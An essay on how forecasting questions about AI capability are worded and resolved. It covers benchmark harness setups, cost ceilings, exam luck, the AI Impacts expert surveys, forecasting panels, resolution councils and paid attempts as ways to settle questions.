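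A forecasting question has to specify the test setup as well as the leaderboard. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% in the standard setup, below Claude Fable 5.2, so Anthropic has the best model by that measure, while OpenAI has the best when models use tools built by their developers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 49.8% or 97.5%, depending on the setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) drew attention to the problem in July, when the company's GPT-5.6 Sol was doing badly in the official tests. In September, ARC Prize decided to publish both kinds of score from then on, one to compare models under identical conditions and the other to show how well each model does with its developer's tools.

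Outsiders have changed the conditions much further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) added software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95%. Part of the improvement came from reruns. The researchers checked the model's score on each game and, if it was below 80, ran the model again at a higher setting and kept the better score.

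The higher score is the relevant one for a company that wants AI to do a job, because the company can add whatever software it likes. The standard score is more useful to someone who wants to know how a model copes with a task nobody has prepared it for. The ARC Prize Foundation says it excludes custom software from its official tests because such software contains the intelligence of the people who wrote it.

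### How much a cost ceiling delays a Yes

The cost of a given level of AI performance falls quickly, so a cost ceiling usually delays success more than it prevents it. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. If the first system to succeed costs *k* times the ceiling, and costs fall by a factor of *g* each year, the wait in years is

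ln(*k*) / ln(*g*).

For a system 100 times over the ceiling, the wait is ln(100) / ln(13), or about 1.8 years. Even if costs fall much more slowly, it is still only a few years.

| Cost of the first success | Wait if costs fall 13-fold a year | Wait if costs fall 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the ceiling | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 100 times the ceiling | 1.8 years | 2.9 years |
| 1,000 times the ceiling | 2.7 years | 4.3 years |

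A delay of 1.8 years can make a short-term question much less likely to resolve yes and barely affect a long-term one. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that some system will gain the capability, if none has yet, and that the first one will cost 100 times the ceiling, which causes the 1.8-year delay. The probability that the capability will exist within two years is 51%, but the probability that a system will also meet the ceiling by then is only 7%. Over ten years, the probabilities are 97% and 95%.

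ARC-AGI-2 fits this pattern. Commercial models had effectively saturated it by March 2026, and four prize entries passed 85% in a competition that stopped accepting submissions on November 2. The prize conditions therefore added about eight months, including the time open-source models needed to catch up. At Epoch AI's rate, costs fall about 5.5-fold in eight months.

The delay becomes permanent if the contest ends first. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* planned to carry over its $150,000 bonus for reaching 85% to 2027 if nobody won it. Without such a plan, a system that becomes cheap enough a month after the last contest cannot compete, and a question tied to the contest resolves No.

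A limit can also appear where forecasters are unlikely to look. In July 2026, the ARC Prize leaderboard displayed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, according to a note below it. The foundation's tests of GPT-6 Astra in September each cost more than $17,000. Anyone forecasting the top score on the leaderboard would have needed to know whether the limit still applied.

Those tests also show that a cost ceiling does not always favor modest systems. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra got its best score, 62.7%, at its highest level of reasoning, and that run was also the cheapest, at $26,000. With reasoning switched off, the model scored 35.2% and cost almost $50,000. A $30,000 ceiling would have excluded every reasoning setting except the highest.

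Some questions cap the cost of an attempt at "no more than a human would cost", which is very loose because a human's cost can be calculated in different ways. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game before bonuses. It also calculated that electricity equal to the energy a brain uses would cost 0.067 cents per game. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second. If costs fall 13-fold each year, the choice between them moves the expected date by 3.8 years.

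### Luck in the exam

Organizers can fix the time, the tools and the budget and still produce an exam that happens to suit AI. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that this happened in the year AI first achieved gold scores. It bases this on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, which run from 5 for the easiest problems to 50 for brutal ones.

| 2025 problem | Difficulty rating | Solved by Google's and OpenAI's models |
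|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | 50 | No |

An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 there was only one hard problem, and it was among the three hardest since 2000. AI had already solved problems rated harder than the other five. A Google model solved one rated 30 from the American national olympiad that spring, and AlphaProof solved one rated 40 in 2024. A system that could solve only problems rated up to 26 would have scored 35 points in 2025, the same as one that could solve everything up to 49, so no one could have told the two apart by their gold medals.

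The exam's difficulty had a large effect on the chance of gold. A system that solves every problem rated up to 30 and none above would solve four problems in a typical year, which was enough for gold in three of the ten years before 2025. Its chance of gold would be roughly 30% in most years, but in 2025 it would have been certain to win gold. The selection of problems that year was a distractor for anyone who wanted to know how well AI handles Olympiad problems in general.

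One of Epoch AI's forecasts shows how such luck can produce a misleading Yes. Before the contest, Epoch AI gave a 5% chance that a language model would either find a creative solution or solve Problem 3 or Problem 6, which are normally the hardest. Both companies' models solved Problem 3, which met the condition. But Problem 3 was unusually easy that year, and Epoch AI found that the models had solved it with the same straightforward approach that people use.

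Defenders of the result can reply that everyone agreed on gold as the threshold before seeing the problems. If critics can dismiss a success because the exam was easy, they can probably find some reason to dismiss any success. Forecasters also knew that the exam's difficulty varies and could allow for it in their probabilities.

This reply settles how to resolve the question, and it is a fair answer to anyone who brought up luck only after losing a bet. It is weaker against Epoch AI, which had called medals "a fickle metric" before the contest and warned that even a gold medal for AlphaProof might provide no new information. The threshold was also not entirely fixed, because gold goes to roughly the top 8% of students and the score it requires depends on how well they do that year. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 got silver for 28 points in 2024, but the same score has won gold in other years.

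Epoch AI did think the gold scores showed one real advance, in reliability. Each model had a single submission per problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap, in ordinary language that no software could check for it. A model with an 87% chance of completing each proof has only an even chance of completing all five, yet models from two companies did so in the same week.

Question writers can reduce the role of luck by asking about the average over several contests, or about the hardest problem an AI has solved on a published scale. The second option depends on the judgment of whoever rates the problems. A perfect score is a simpler target, because a system can't reach it by doing well only on the easier problems. A question about a perfect score would have resolved No in 2025 and Yes in 2026.

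## Asking experts what is feasible

A question writer can also drop the contest and ask people who know the field what AI could do if somebody tried. AI Impacts, a research organization, has surveyed AI researchers in this way since 2016. It asks them when each of a list of tasks will be "feasible". A task counts as feasible once one of the "best resourced labs" could do it in less than a year "if they chose to", and respondents should ignore whether any lab would.

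In the birdsong model, this feasibility clause sets *a*, the chance of an attempt, to 1. The chances of eligibility and acceptance, *e* and *v*, drop out because nobody has to enter a contest or confirm a result. If respondents follow the instructions, they estimate only P(C).

### The clause, phrase by phrase

Asking what the "best resourced labs" could do accounts for tasks that only small teams attempt. The Angry Birds contest's lack of interest no longer matters, because the question is what a laboratory like Google DeepMind could have done. Secret systems also count, so release dates and open-source rules have no effect. But the phrase doesn't settle which laboratories qualify. The richest AI companies in 2016 were not the best at robotics, and the tasks include folding laundry and assembling LEGO. Respondents have to decide for themselves whether such a company could hire the robotics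 experts it lacked.

The definition requires only that a laboratory "could implement it", so nobody has to announce anything, but it doesn't specify how well the system has to work. Some task descriptions do. For example, the task for the computer game StarCraft II requires beating the best human players at least half the time, but the LEGO task requires a robot that can assemble any set, without specifying how often it may fail.

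The one-year limit allows for programs that nobody has built yet. It also means a task becomes feasible up to a year before anyone could finish the work, so the predicted date for feasibility should be earlier than the predicted date for achievement, even if a laboratory starts immediately.

The clause does not limit how much a laboratory may spend in the year, and the leading laboratories can afford far more now than in 2016. A task can therefore become feasible because laboratories have grown richer, even if their methods have not changed, so respondents have to forecast funding as well as technology.

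The phrase "if they chose to" has the largest effect, because it removes commercial interest, fashion and fear of bad publicity from the question. Conditions within the task itself still apply, however hard a laboratory tries. Several tasks added in 2023, including solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, require the AI to work "without more input from humans", which is the kind of condition discussed in the previous section.

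### The 2023 survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the third AI Impacts survey, run in October 2023. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published the year before at one of six leading AI venues and offered them $50 each. It received answers from 2,778, or 15% of those it reached. The survey covered 39 tasks, but each respondent saw only four, so each task received around 250 estimates.

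An estimate consisted of three pairs of a probability and a year. Half the respondents got fixed probabilities and supplied the years: how long until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the task is feasible? The other half got fixed years and supplied the probabilities, usually for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The researchers fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and averaged the curves. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that respondent *i* gives to feasibility by year *t*, the combined forecast from *n* respondents is

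*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) × [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)],

and the headline date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%. For all but six of the 39 tasks, that year was within a decade.

The headline date can be one that hardly anyone had in mind. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the answers and found two large groups of respondents when the question was whether all occupations would be automated by 2080 or 2100. One group gave probabilities near zero and the other gave probabilities near one. If two groups like these are the same size, their average is about 50%, a probability nobody in either group gave.

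### Tasks and occupations

Besides the 39 tasks, the survey asked when AI would outperform people at everything. It asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", which is reached when machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" and excluded work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

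An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation. The second question is even slightly easier to satisfy, because it's enough that the machines *could* be built. The answers came out the other way around in all three surveys, as Grace and colleagues report:

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
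|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so the 69-year gap doesn't require any respondent to have been inconsistent. But random groups of this size (1,714 for tasks and 774 for occupations in 2023) shouldn't differ that much in what they believe about AI, so the wording or the surrounding questions must have caused most of the gap.

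Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what accounts for it, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Only the question about occupations followed questions about particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher, and whichever job the respondent thought would be among the last to be automated). In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) had suggested two more explanations, based on their experience of testing the questions. People may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may think full automation requires employers to adopt the machines, despite being told otherwise.

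The first explanation can't do much of the work. Using the survey's original method, Adamczewski puts the 20% point for occupations at 2051, by which time the forecast for tasks had already passed 50%. Let *s* be the chance that science continues undisturbed until then. If the assumption about disruption were the only difference between the questions, then

0.20 ≥ *s* × 0.50,

so *s* could be at most 40%. Respondents would have to think it more likely than not that a disaster would hold back science before the middle of the century.

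Physical work doesn't look like the main cause either. When respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common categories were computing and mathematics (91 answers), the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners (56). This evidence is limited, because computer scientists may have thought of their own jobs first.

The two remaining explanations, the effect of thinking about particular jobs and the confusion with adoption, could work together. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon may also picture hospitals, regulators and patients, and struggle to ignore them a minute later. If so, adoption still influences respondents' answers even though the feasibility clause excludes it from the question. The survey can't confirm this, but a future one could test it by asking half its respondents about occupations without the list of jobs.

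Adamczewski treats the two questions as different wordings of the same one and combines them with equal weight, which gives a median date of 2073. One reason is that readers tend to pick a single number anyway. Of seven articles that cited either forecast, six gave only the one for tasks and one gave both. A combined figure would stop people from choosing the date they like. But the two groups may have been answering different questions, and giving both dates at least shows readers how much the wording matters. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining them is an improvement.

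### Years or probabilities

A second wording effect occurs even when the question's meaning stays the same. Respondents given fixed probabilities gave answers that implied a 50% chance of all tasks being automated within 17 years, compared with 34 years for respondents given fixed years.

The raw answers show the same contradiction before any curve fitting. These are medians from Adamczewski's reanalysis:

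| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| How many years until a 50% chance? | 20 | 70 |
| What is the chance within 10 years? | 10% | 0% |
| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |

The typical respondent in the first row put the chance for tasks after 20 years at 50%, while the typical respondent in the last row put the chance after 20 years at 30%.

The researchers say in the preprint that they don't know which version is more accurate, and they give both equal weight. The pattern also doesn't hold for every task. Levermore (2023), who graded the 2016 survey, sampled ten of its tasks and found that asking about fixed years produced later forecasts for five, similar forecasts for three and earlier forecasts for two.

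AI Impacts addresses this by keeping the wording constant. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, which is less than the 17-year difference between the two ways of asking. But both surveys asked both ways, so the wording can't explain the change. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. The surveys are better evidence of which way expert opinion is moving than of when anything will happen.

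### Bestsellers, hit songs, poker and a street race

Four of the narrower tasks mention an event that depends on an audience, an organizer or luck. The survey had used nearly identical descriptions since 2016, so early forecasts exist for these tasks. The dates below are the years by which the median respondent in 2016 thought each task had an even chance of being feasible, and the last column gives Levermore's verdicts.

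| Task as worded in the survey | Even chance by | Met by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker" | 2019 | Yes |
| "Compose a song that is good enough to reach the US Top 40" | 2026 | No |
| "Beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets", with a two-legged robot | 2026 | No |
| Write fiction "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list" | 2046 | No |

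The words "well enough" and "good enough" mean that the task, too, requires only the ability, so it can be feasible without a casino giving a program a seat or a publisher printing its novel. But the charts in the survey papers shorten the descriptions to labels such as "World Series of Poker" and "NYT best-selling fiction", so a reader who sees only the chart will take them for forecasts of when an AI will actually win the tournament or make the list.

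Poker shows how much the extra words can matter. Suppose 10,000 people enter a tournament and a superb program is ten times as likely to win as the average entrant. It has a 0.1% chance of winning, so it would need to play nearly 700 tournaments for an even chance of winning at least one. A question that resolved only when the program won would therefore measure almost nothing about how well it plays. Asking about the standard of play avoids this problem, but the standard is unclear because amateurs have won the World Series of Poker, so many ordinary entrants evidently play well enough to win it with luck. Respondents presumably had in mind a program that beats the best professionals.

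"Good enough" is vaguer still for fiction. A place on the bestseller list depends on the author's name, the publisher's marketing and what else comes out that week, and plenty of novels that sell badly are as good as the ones on the list. The standard is low if a novel only has to match the worst bestsellers in quality, but high if it has to sell as many copies under an unknown name. If readers know that a machine wrote it, curiosity or hostility could outweigh quality. According to AI Impacts, the combined forecast in 2023 put this task at around 2030, less than half as far away as the forecast from the year before. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which is an obvious reason for respondents to expect better writing sooner, but it didn't clarify what a novel needs to make the list.

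In the case of the race, it was clear that a robot could beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometers before it had raced against them. In April 2025, the winning robot in a half-marathon for humanoid robots in Beijing took about two hours and 40 minutes. A year later, a robot built by the phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. At that average speed, it would cover 5 kilometers in just under 12 minutes, and no person has run that distance in under 12 and a half.

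The one-year allowance makes the date of feasibility even earlier. If Honor needed no more than a year to reach that speed, the task was already feasible in the spring of 2025, when the fastest robot in the race was far slower than an amateur runner. A respondent watching that race would have found it hard to believe that the task was feasible.

Songs are a more mixed case, because success depended heavily on the chart. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk", by the AI-generated act Breaking Rust, reached first place on Billboard's chart of country song downloads in the US. So few people still buy downloads that a few thousand sales can top the chart, which makes this weak evidence that the song could have reached the Top 40. In January 2026, a largely AI-generated song by Jacub led Spotify's chart in Sweden, but the industry body that runs the country's official chart excluded it for that reason.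 The song's producers said people had made it, using AI as a tool.

The Swedish song is the better evidence of capability, even though the official chart has no record of it, because a large audience chose to listen to it in a market much smaller than the American one. But if the producers' account is right, the song doesn't fully meet the survey's description, which requires the AI system to output the complete song. Songs of this kind probably became feasible before any appeared on an official chart, and none will appear on a chart that bans AI music.

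### Whether anyone can score the forecasts

The main objection to feasibility questions is that the answers can't always be checked. A laboratory can show that a task was feasible by performing it in public, but the task may have been feasible even if no laboratory did so.

When Levermore graded the 2016 survey, he counted a task as feasible only if a laboratory had done it and disclosed it, and he allowed an extra year for the work. He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had met this standard by February 2023, with a 90% range of 7 to 15, and estimated that the experts had expected about 9. He acknowledged that his count was probably too low, since it left out anything that laboratories had kept secret or hadn't bothered to try.

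He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21, or 0.19 in another version of Levermore's post. They would have scored worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away, or 1.5 times as close.

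That is a respectable result, but it depends on the grader's reading of "feasible". The experts had given poker a 90% chance, so Levermore's Yes added a squared error of only 0.01. A stricter grader who required a win at the World Series would have recorded a No, for an error of 0.81. Across 32 tasks, this one change would raise the average squared error from 0.21 to about 0.235 and remove more than half of the experts' advantage over someone who always says 50%.

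Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the survey has value even if the forecasts are unreliable. It shows what researchers think, and so corrected the common claim that nobody working in AI worried about catastrophe. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of thousands of well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. Grace recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates that call for closer study.

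This is a good defense of asking researchers about their views. It works less well for dates, because an estimate that doubles from 17 to 34 years when the form of the question changes isn't a settled opinion. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable" rather than divided. Respondents also had no particular reason to work hard at the numbers, since they received the same payment whatever they answered. The researchers estimated that the median respondent would need 16 minutes for the whole survey.

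A government can still use such a survey to see which tasks experts expect AI to do first, and whether they have changed their minds since the last survey. To judge how far to trust a particular date, it needs forecasters with a track record on questions that have resolved.

### Panels with questions that resolve

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on existential risk, now surveys a panel of experts, mainly about outcomes that can be checked later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, along with members of the public. In one question, respondents forecast how much global private investment in AI the website Our World in Data will report for 2030. The median expert answered $260 billion, compared with $130 billion for 2024. Other questions cover what share of US electricity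 AI will use and how many adults will say they use AI for companionship every day.

A question about investment resolves to a number from a specific source, so the institute can score each expert. But the answer depends on factors the feasibility clause was meant to remove. Investors could lose interest while the technology improves, or Our World in Data could change its definition of investment. These questions suit an economist who wants to know about spending and use, but they measure capability only indirectly.

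LEAP also asked directly about the speed of progress by describing slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. No public event could settle which scenario had come true, so the institute asked respondents to predict what share of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the closest match to reality. *Introducing LEAP* then reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

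*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that a share of panelists isn't a probability, and the institute corrected its report. An expert who is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario assigns zero probability to a majority choosing it. Another expert may think there is a 46% chance that half the panel will choose it and a 54% chance that nobody will. Both expect an average share of 23%, so the published figure of 23% is compatible with any probability from zero to 46% that at least half the panel will choose the rapid scenario.

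The method gives the question an answer, which the questions in the AI Impacts survey never had. But respondents have to forecast both AI progress and their colleagues' opinions, including how those colleagues will judge a world that matches only parts of a scenario.

Forecasts with short deadlines produce a track record sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey that asked for predictions about a single year. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The same forecasters gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Their accuracy on benchmarks is some reason to take that date seriously, but one year of accurate benchmark forecasts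 can't test a forecast about abilities that no benchmark covers.

A survey could ask the same people both kinds of question about the same task. Suppose a respondent gives an 80% chance that a task will be feasible by the end of 2028, and a 50% chance that somebody will have done it publicly by then. Anything done publicly was feasible, so she is implying that if the task is feasible by the deadline, there is a roughly 63% chance (50/80) that somebody will have done it publicly by then. Researchers can score her second answer in 2029, but they can score the first only if a panel judges afterward what a laboratory could have done.

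## Settling a question when nobody has made the attempt

Suppose that in 2000 a forecaster predicted that by 2020 a computer program could become superhuman at the board game Othello purely by playing against itself. The forecaster was very probably right about the technology. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way, and the same design should work for Othello. But if nobody builds the Othello program, a question that requires one resolves No.

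*AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, by Ben Goldhaber and the pseudonymous Terraform, introduced the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a panel of AI researchers, in 2019. The council's founders suggested asking a counterfactual question when nobody has attempted the task. Their example supposes that someone ran an experiment with the AI technology of 2020 and a stated limit on resources. The question resolves Yes if it seems, with more than 95% confidence, that the experimenter could have created a superhuman Othello program that learned only from self-play. Like the feasibility clause in the AI Impacts surveys, this wording ignores whether anyone would choose to try. But to resolve the question, somebody must judge an experiment that never took place.

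The 95% threshold guards against a careless Yes, but it makes a No hard to interpret. Suppose a forecaster expects the judges to end up at one of three levels of confidence:

| Judges' confidence that it could be done | Chance that they reach this view | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50% | Yes |
| 70% | 30% | No |
| 10% | 20% | No |

If the judges are well calibrated, the probability that the program was possible is

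0.5 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.72.

However, the question has only a 50% chance of resolving Yes. If it resolves No, a reader who concludes that the program was impossible for AI has a 46% chance of being wrong.

### A council of experts

The founders planned to start the council with at least five members and perhaps expand it to 20 or more. Members had to be at least PhD students in AI, and the founders wanted them to come from different organizations and branches of the field. They would meet about once a quarter to settle a batch of questions by majority vote, without having to give reasons. Each member would spend roughly five to nine hours on a batch, for a symbolic fee. Besides counterfactuals, the council would rule on comparisons between benchmarks and on disputed terms such as "hardcoded knowledge".

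Anyone running a forecasting project could ask the council for a verdict. Parallel, the founders' company, provided a form, *AI Forecasting Resolution Council Request*, that required the exact wording the council members would see. According to the form, forecasters should know this wording too, because otherwise they and the members might answer different questions. Parallel would reply within a week on whether the council could take the request, and it might prepare a briefing for the members.

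The council doesn't seem to have accomplished much. Its founders intended to add its verdicts to their AI Forecasting Dictionary, but Parallel's *Scalable, collaborative resolution standards* (2019) still lists version 0.3.0 as the latest release, with a 2019 copyright date. No published verdict is known, although the council also accepted private requests. In 2023, *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, named a "resolution council" as the source for many of its answers. It referred readers to a separate document explaining what such a council could be, so there was probably no active one at the time.

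Sempere observes that forecasting projects tend to end when the person running them moves on. This is a particular problem for councils, because a question written today may not need a verdict for ten years. A council with a 15% chance of dissolving each year has about a 20% chance of lasting that long. Anyone writing a question that relies on a council should therefore name who takes over if it dissolves.

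Permanent institutions are a safer choice. In 2016, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, brought 11 computer scientists together for two days to rate how well AI could do on its tests of adults' literacy, numeracy and problem-solving. *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021* describes a repeat of the assessment five years later. The OECD's aim was to inform education and labor policy, but a question writer could use the next assessment as a resolution source. The experts rate potential performance, so nobody has to enter an AI in the test.

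### More than one way to reach a Yes

The council's founders also published 76 questions about AI. One asked whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a high school mathematics exam by 2021, and it could resolve Yes in any of three ways:

- A credible report gives a neural network a score of at least 70% on the problems from a 2019 DeepMind paper.
- A council of experts judges it 95% likely that a sufficiently competent laboratory could build such a model if it tried.
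- A council judges, with 95% confidence, that a neural network's performance on another benchmark is equally impressive.

A published score on the named test can resolve the question Yes without anyone's opinion. The judgment about a competent laboratory covers the case where nobody tries the test, and the comparison with other benchmarks covers the case where researchers have moved on to a newer one, as they did with SWE-bench Verified. The question can't resolve No until the council has met and rejected both alternatives. This means many meetings, because only about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve Yes, according to Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*.

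Each extra route also brings its own mistakes. Suppose the capability has a 50% chance of existing. If it exists, the named test has a 30% chance of producing a Yes, the judgment about a competent laboratory 60%, and the comparison 20%. If it doesn't exist, the chances are 1%, 5% and 5%. Treating the routes as independent gives these results:

| | Named test only | All three routes |
|---|---|---|
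| Chance of a Yes if the capability exists | 30% | 78% |
| Chance of a Yes if it doesn't | 1% | 11% |
| Probability of the capability after a Yes | 97% | 88% |
| Probability of the capability after a No | 41% | 20% |

A Yes becomes somewhat less reliable, but a No becomes much more informative. The real improvement would be smaller, because one council decides two of the routes and would often make the same mistake in both. None of the routes helps when developers have tuned a model to the named test. The founders acknowledged this weakness, even though they rated the question as highly robust.

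Manifold's market on the Olympiad bet used a simple version of this method, since either bettor could concede. Jacob Pfau's Manifold market *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* went further. It would resolve Yes if an AI system beat Metaculus' combined forecast before 2026. If none did, and no negative result came out in the last quarter of 2025, it would resolve to Pfau's probability that an existing system could do it with four months of one engineer's time.

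Resolving to a probability removes the problem with the 95% threshold. In the Othello example, a share would pay 98, 70 or 10 cents, and the average of 72 cents matches the probability that the program was possible. Resolving this way also changes what traders should consider. One trader who bought No in Pfau's market commented that the feat was possible in principle but might not happen in practice, which under the fallback was a reason to buy Yes.

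Relying on one person has drawbacks, though. Pfau promised not to trade, which removed a conflict of interest but also kept a well-informed person out of the market. The original wording also didn't include the four-month limit. Pfau proposed it in the comments and gave traders a week to object. The limit would have made shares worth less to anyone who had bought them expecting a year of work by a large team.

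### Canceling the question if nobody tries

A question writer can avoid judging an imaginary attempt by canceling the question if nobody makes a real one. Metaculus lets forecasters do this with a "conditional pair", which links two yes-or-no questions, a parent and a child. The parent could be whether any laboratory will attempt the task by 2028, and the child whether any will succeed by then. Forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent resolves Yes and another if it resolves No. Once the parent resolves, Metaculus annuls the forecast for the case that didn't happen.

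This procedure is cheap and needs no panel, but it measures the chance of success in the cases where somebody chooses to try. Laboratories don't choose at random. Suppose the capability exists in half of all possible worlds. Laboratories make an attempt in 80% of those worlds, because they have seen promising results, and in only 20% of the others. If a capable laboratory always succeeds and an incapable one always fails, then

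P(success | attempt) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%.

Even if every forecaster were perfectly calibrated, a reader who took the 80% as the probability that the capability exists would be 30 percentage points too high. The capability exists in only 20% of the cases where nobody tries, but the forecasting record doesn't show this because those questions are canceled.

The error is easier to correct in terms of odds. An attempt is four times as likely when the capability exists as when it doesn't, so conditioning on an attempt multiplies the odds of the capability by four, from 1:1 to 4:1. A reader who knows this ratio can divide by it to recover the original odds. Usually nobody knows the ratio, and it can be less than one. If a military laboratory with a working system avoids public tests while start-ups with weak systems enter them for publicity, the probability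 of success given an attempt will be lower than the probability of the capability.

The writer also has to define an attempt. If an afternoon's work by a hobbyist counts, the question could resolve to a No that means very little. Requiring a minimum budget prevents this but cancels more questions. In the example above, half the questions would already end without a score, and forecasters have less reason to research a question that may never be scored.

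Some conditions are unlikely ever to hold. Sempere gives the example of a forecast that reveals a high risk and prompts people to take precautions. A question about what would have happened without the precautions then can't resolve. Suppose forecasters give a 60% chance that an AI system could disable a country's power stations if the operators left their defenses unchanged. A sensible government would respond by improving the defenses, and nobody could then score the forecast.

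### Paying someone to try

People who want the answer can pay for an attempt. Independent evaluators such as Epoch AI and ARC Prize already run popular benchmarks on new models, but for an obscure task, someone has to fund the attempt specifically.

Commissioned attempts can also remove the selection error at a reasonable price. Suppose a sponsor publishes 20 questions, draws two at random after forecasting closes, pays for a serious attempt at each, and cancels the rest. Because the draw is random, an attempt is equally likely whether or not the capability exists, so the probability of success given an attempt is no longer inflated. At $25,000 per attempt, about what a run of ARC-AGI-3 cost with GPT-6 Astra, the sponsor would spend $50,000 instead of the $500,000 needed to attempt all 20. Attempts that other people choose to make mustn't count, or the selection error will return. However,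 forecasters have to think about 20 questions to receive scores on two.

One working method is enough to show that a system can do a task, so a success settles the question, but a failure rules out only the methods that the team tried. The same model might have succeeded with other instructions, another month of work or different software, and software made a large difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3. The best result of a paid attempt is therefore a lower bound on capability.

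How much a failure should change a forecaster's mind depends on how good the attempt was. Suppose the capability has a 50% chance of existing, and that if it does, a hired team will find a way to demonstrate it 60% of the time. After one failure, the probability of the capability is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29%.

If a second team fails independently, the probability falls to 14%. If both teams read the same papers and try the same tricks, the second failure is weaker evidence. A failure in an evaluator's standard setup also doesn't rule out success with custom software.

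A contractor hired to make the attempt has little reason to keep going after the first obstacle if the full fee is paid regardless of the result, so the sponsor should hold back part of it as a bonus for success. The contractor also shouldn't be able to bet on the question, since it is easy to fail on purpose and the failure would be hard to recognize as deliberate.

A team hired today to settle the Othello question would have to use only methods and hardware available in 2020. This is feasible because researchers had published the important ideas by then. For a question about a commercial model's past capabilities, the team would need access to the original version, which the developer may have withdrawn.

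### The case against judging what could have happened

For some tasks, paying for an attempt is too expensive or dangerous, so experts have to judge the answer instead. Metaculus says questions should concern objective facts, not opinions. A critic of resolution councils can add that forecasters will predict what the judges will decide instead of what the technology can do, that the judges know too little, and that nobody will have much incentive to get the answer right.

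Forecasters have to predict what the judges will think. Sempere notes that asking one group to predict another's opinion adds indirection and makes more work for the organizers. But forecasters have to predict the resolution source for every question, and whether a program could have learned Othello is a matter of fact even if the only available answer is an opinion. The practical danger is that forecasters will study the habits of particular judges. Organizers can prevent this by drawing the judges at random from a large pool after forecasting closes. Using several judges also reduces the effect of individual quirks. If each judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time, but this gain disappears if all five trust the same mistaken argument.

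Lack of information is a more serious problem. *AI safety forecasting questions* considers using a council to resolve a question about the risk of human extinction from a very large training run, but notes that its members might not know more than the forecasters. The same can be true of questions about capability. In early July 2025, forecasters were lowering their odds that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad. A council of outsiders meeting then to decide whether AI could do so would almost certainly have fallen short of 95% confidence and resolved the question No, only weeks before AI reached that score.

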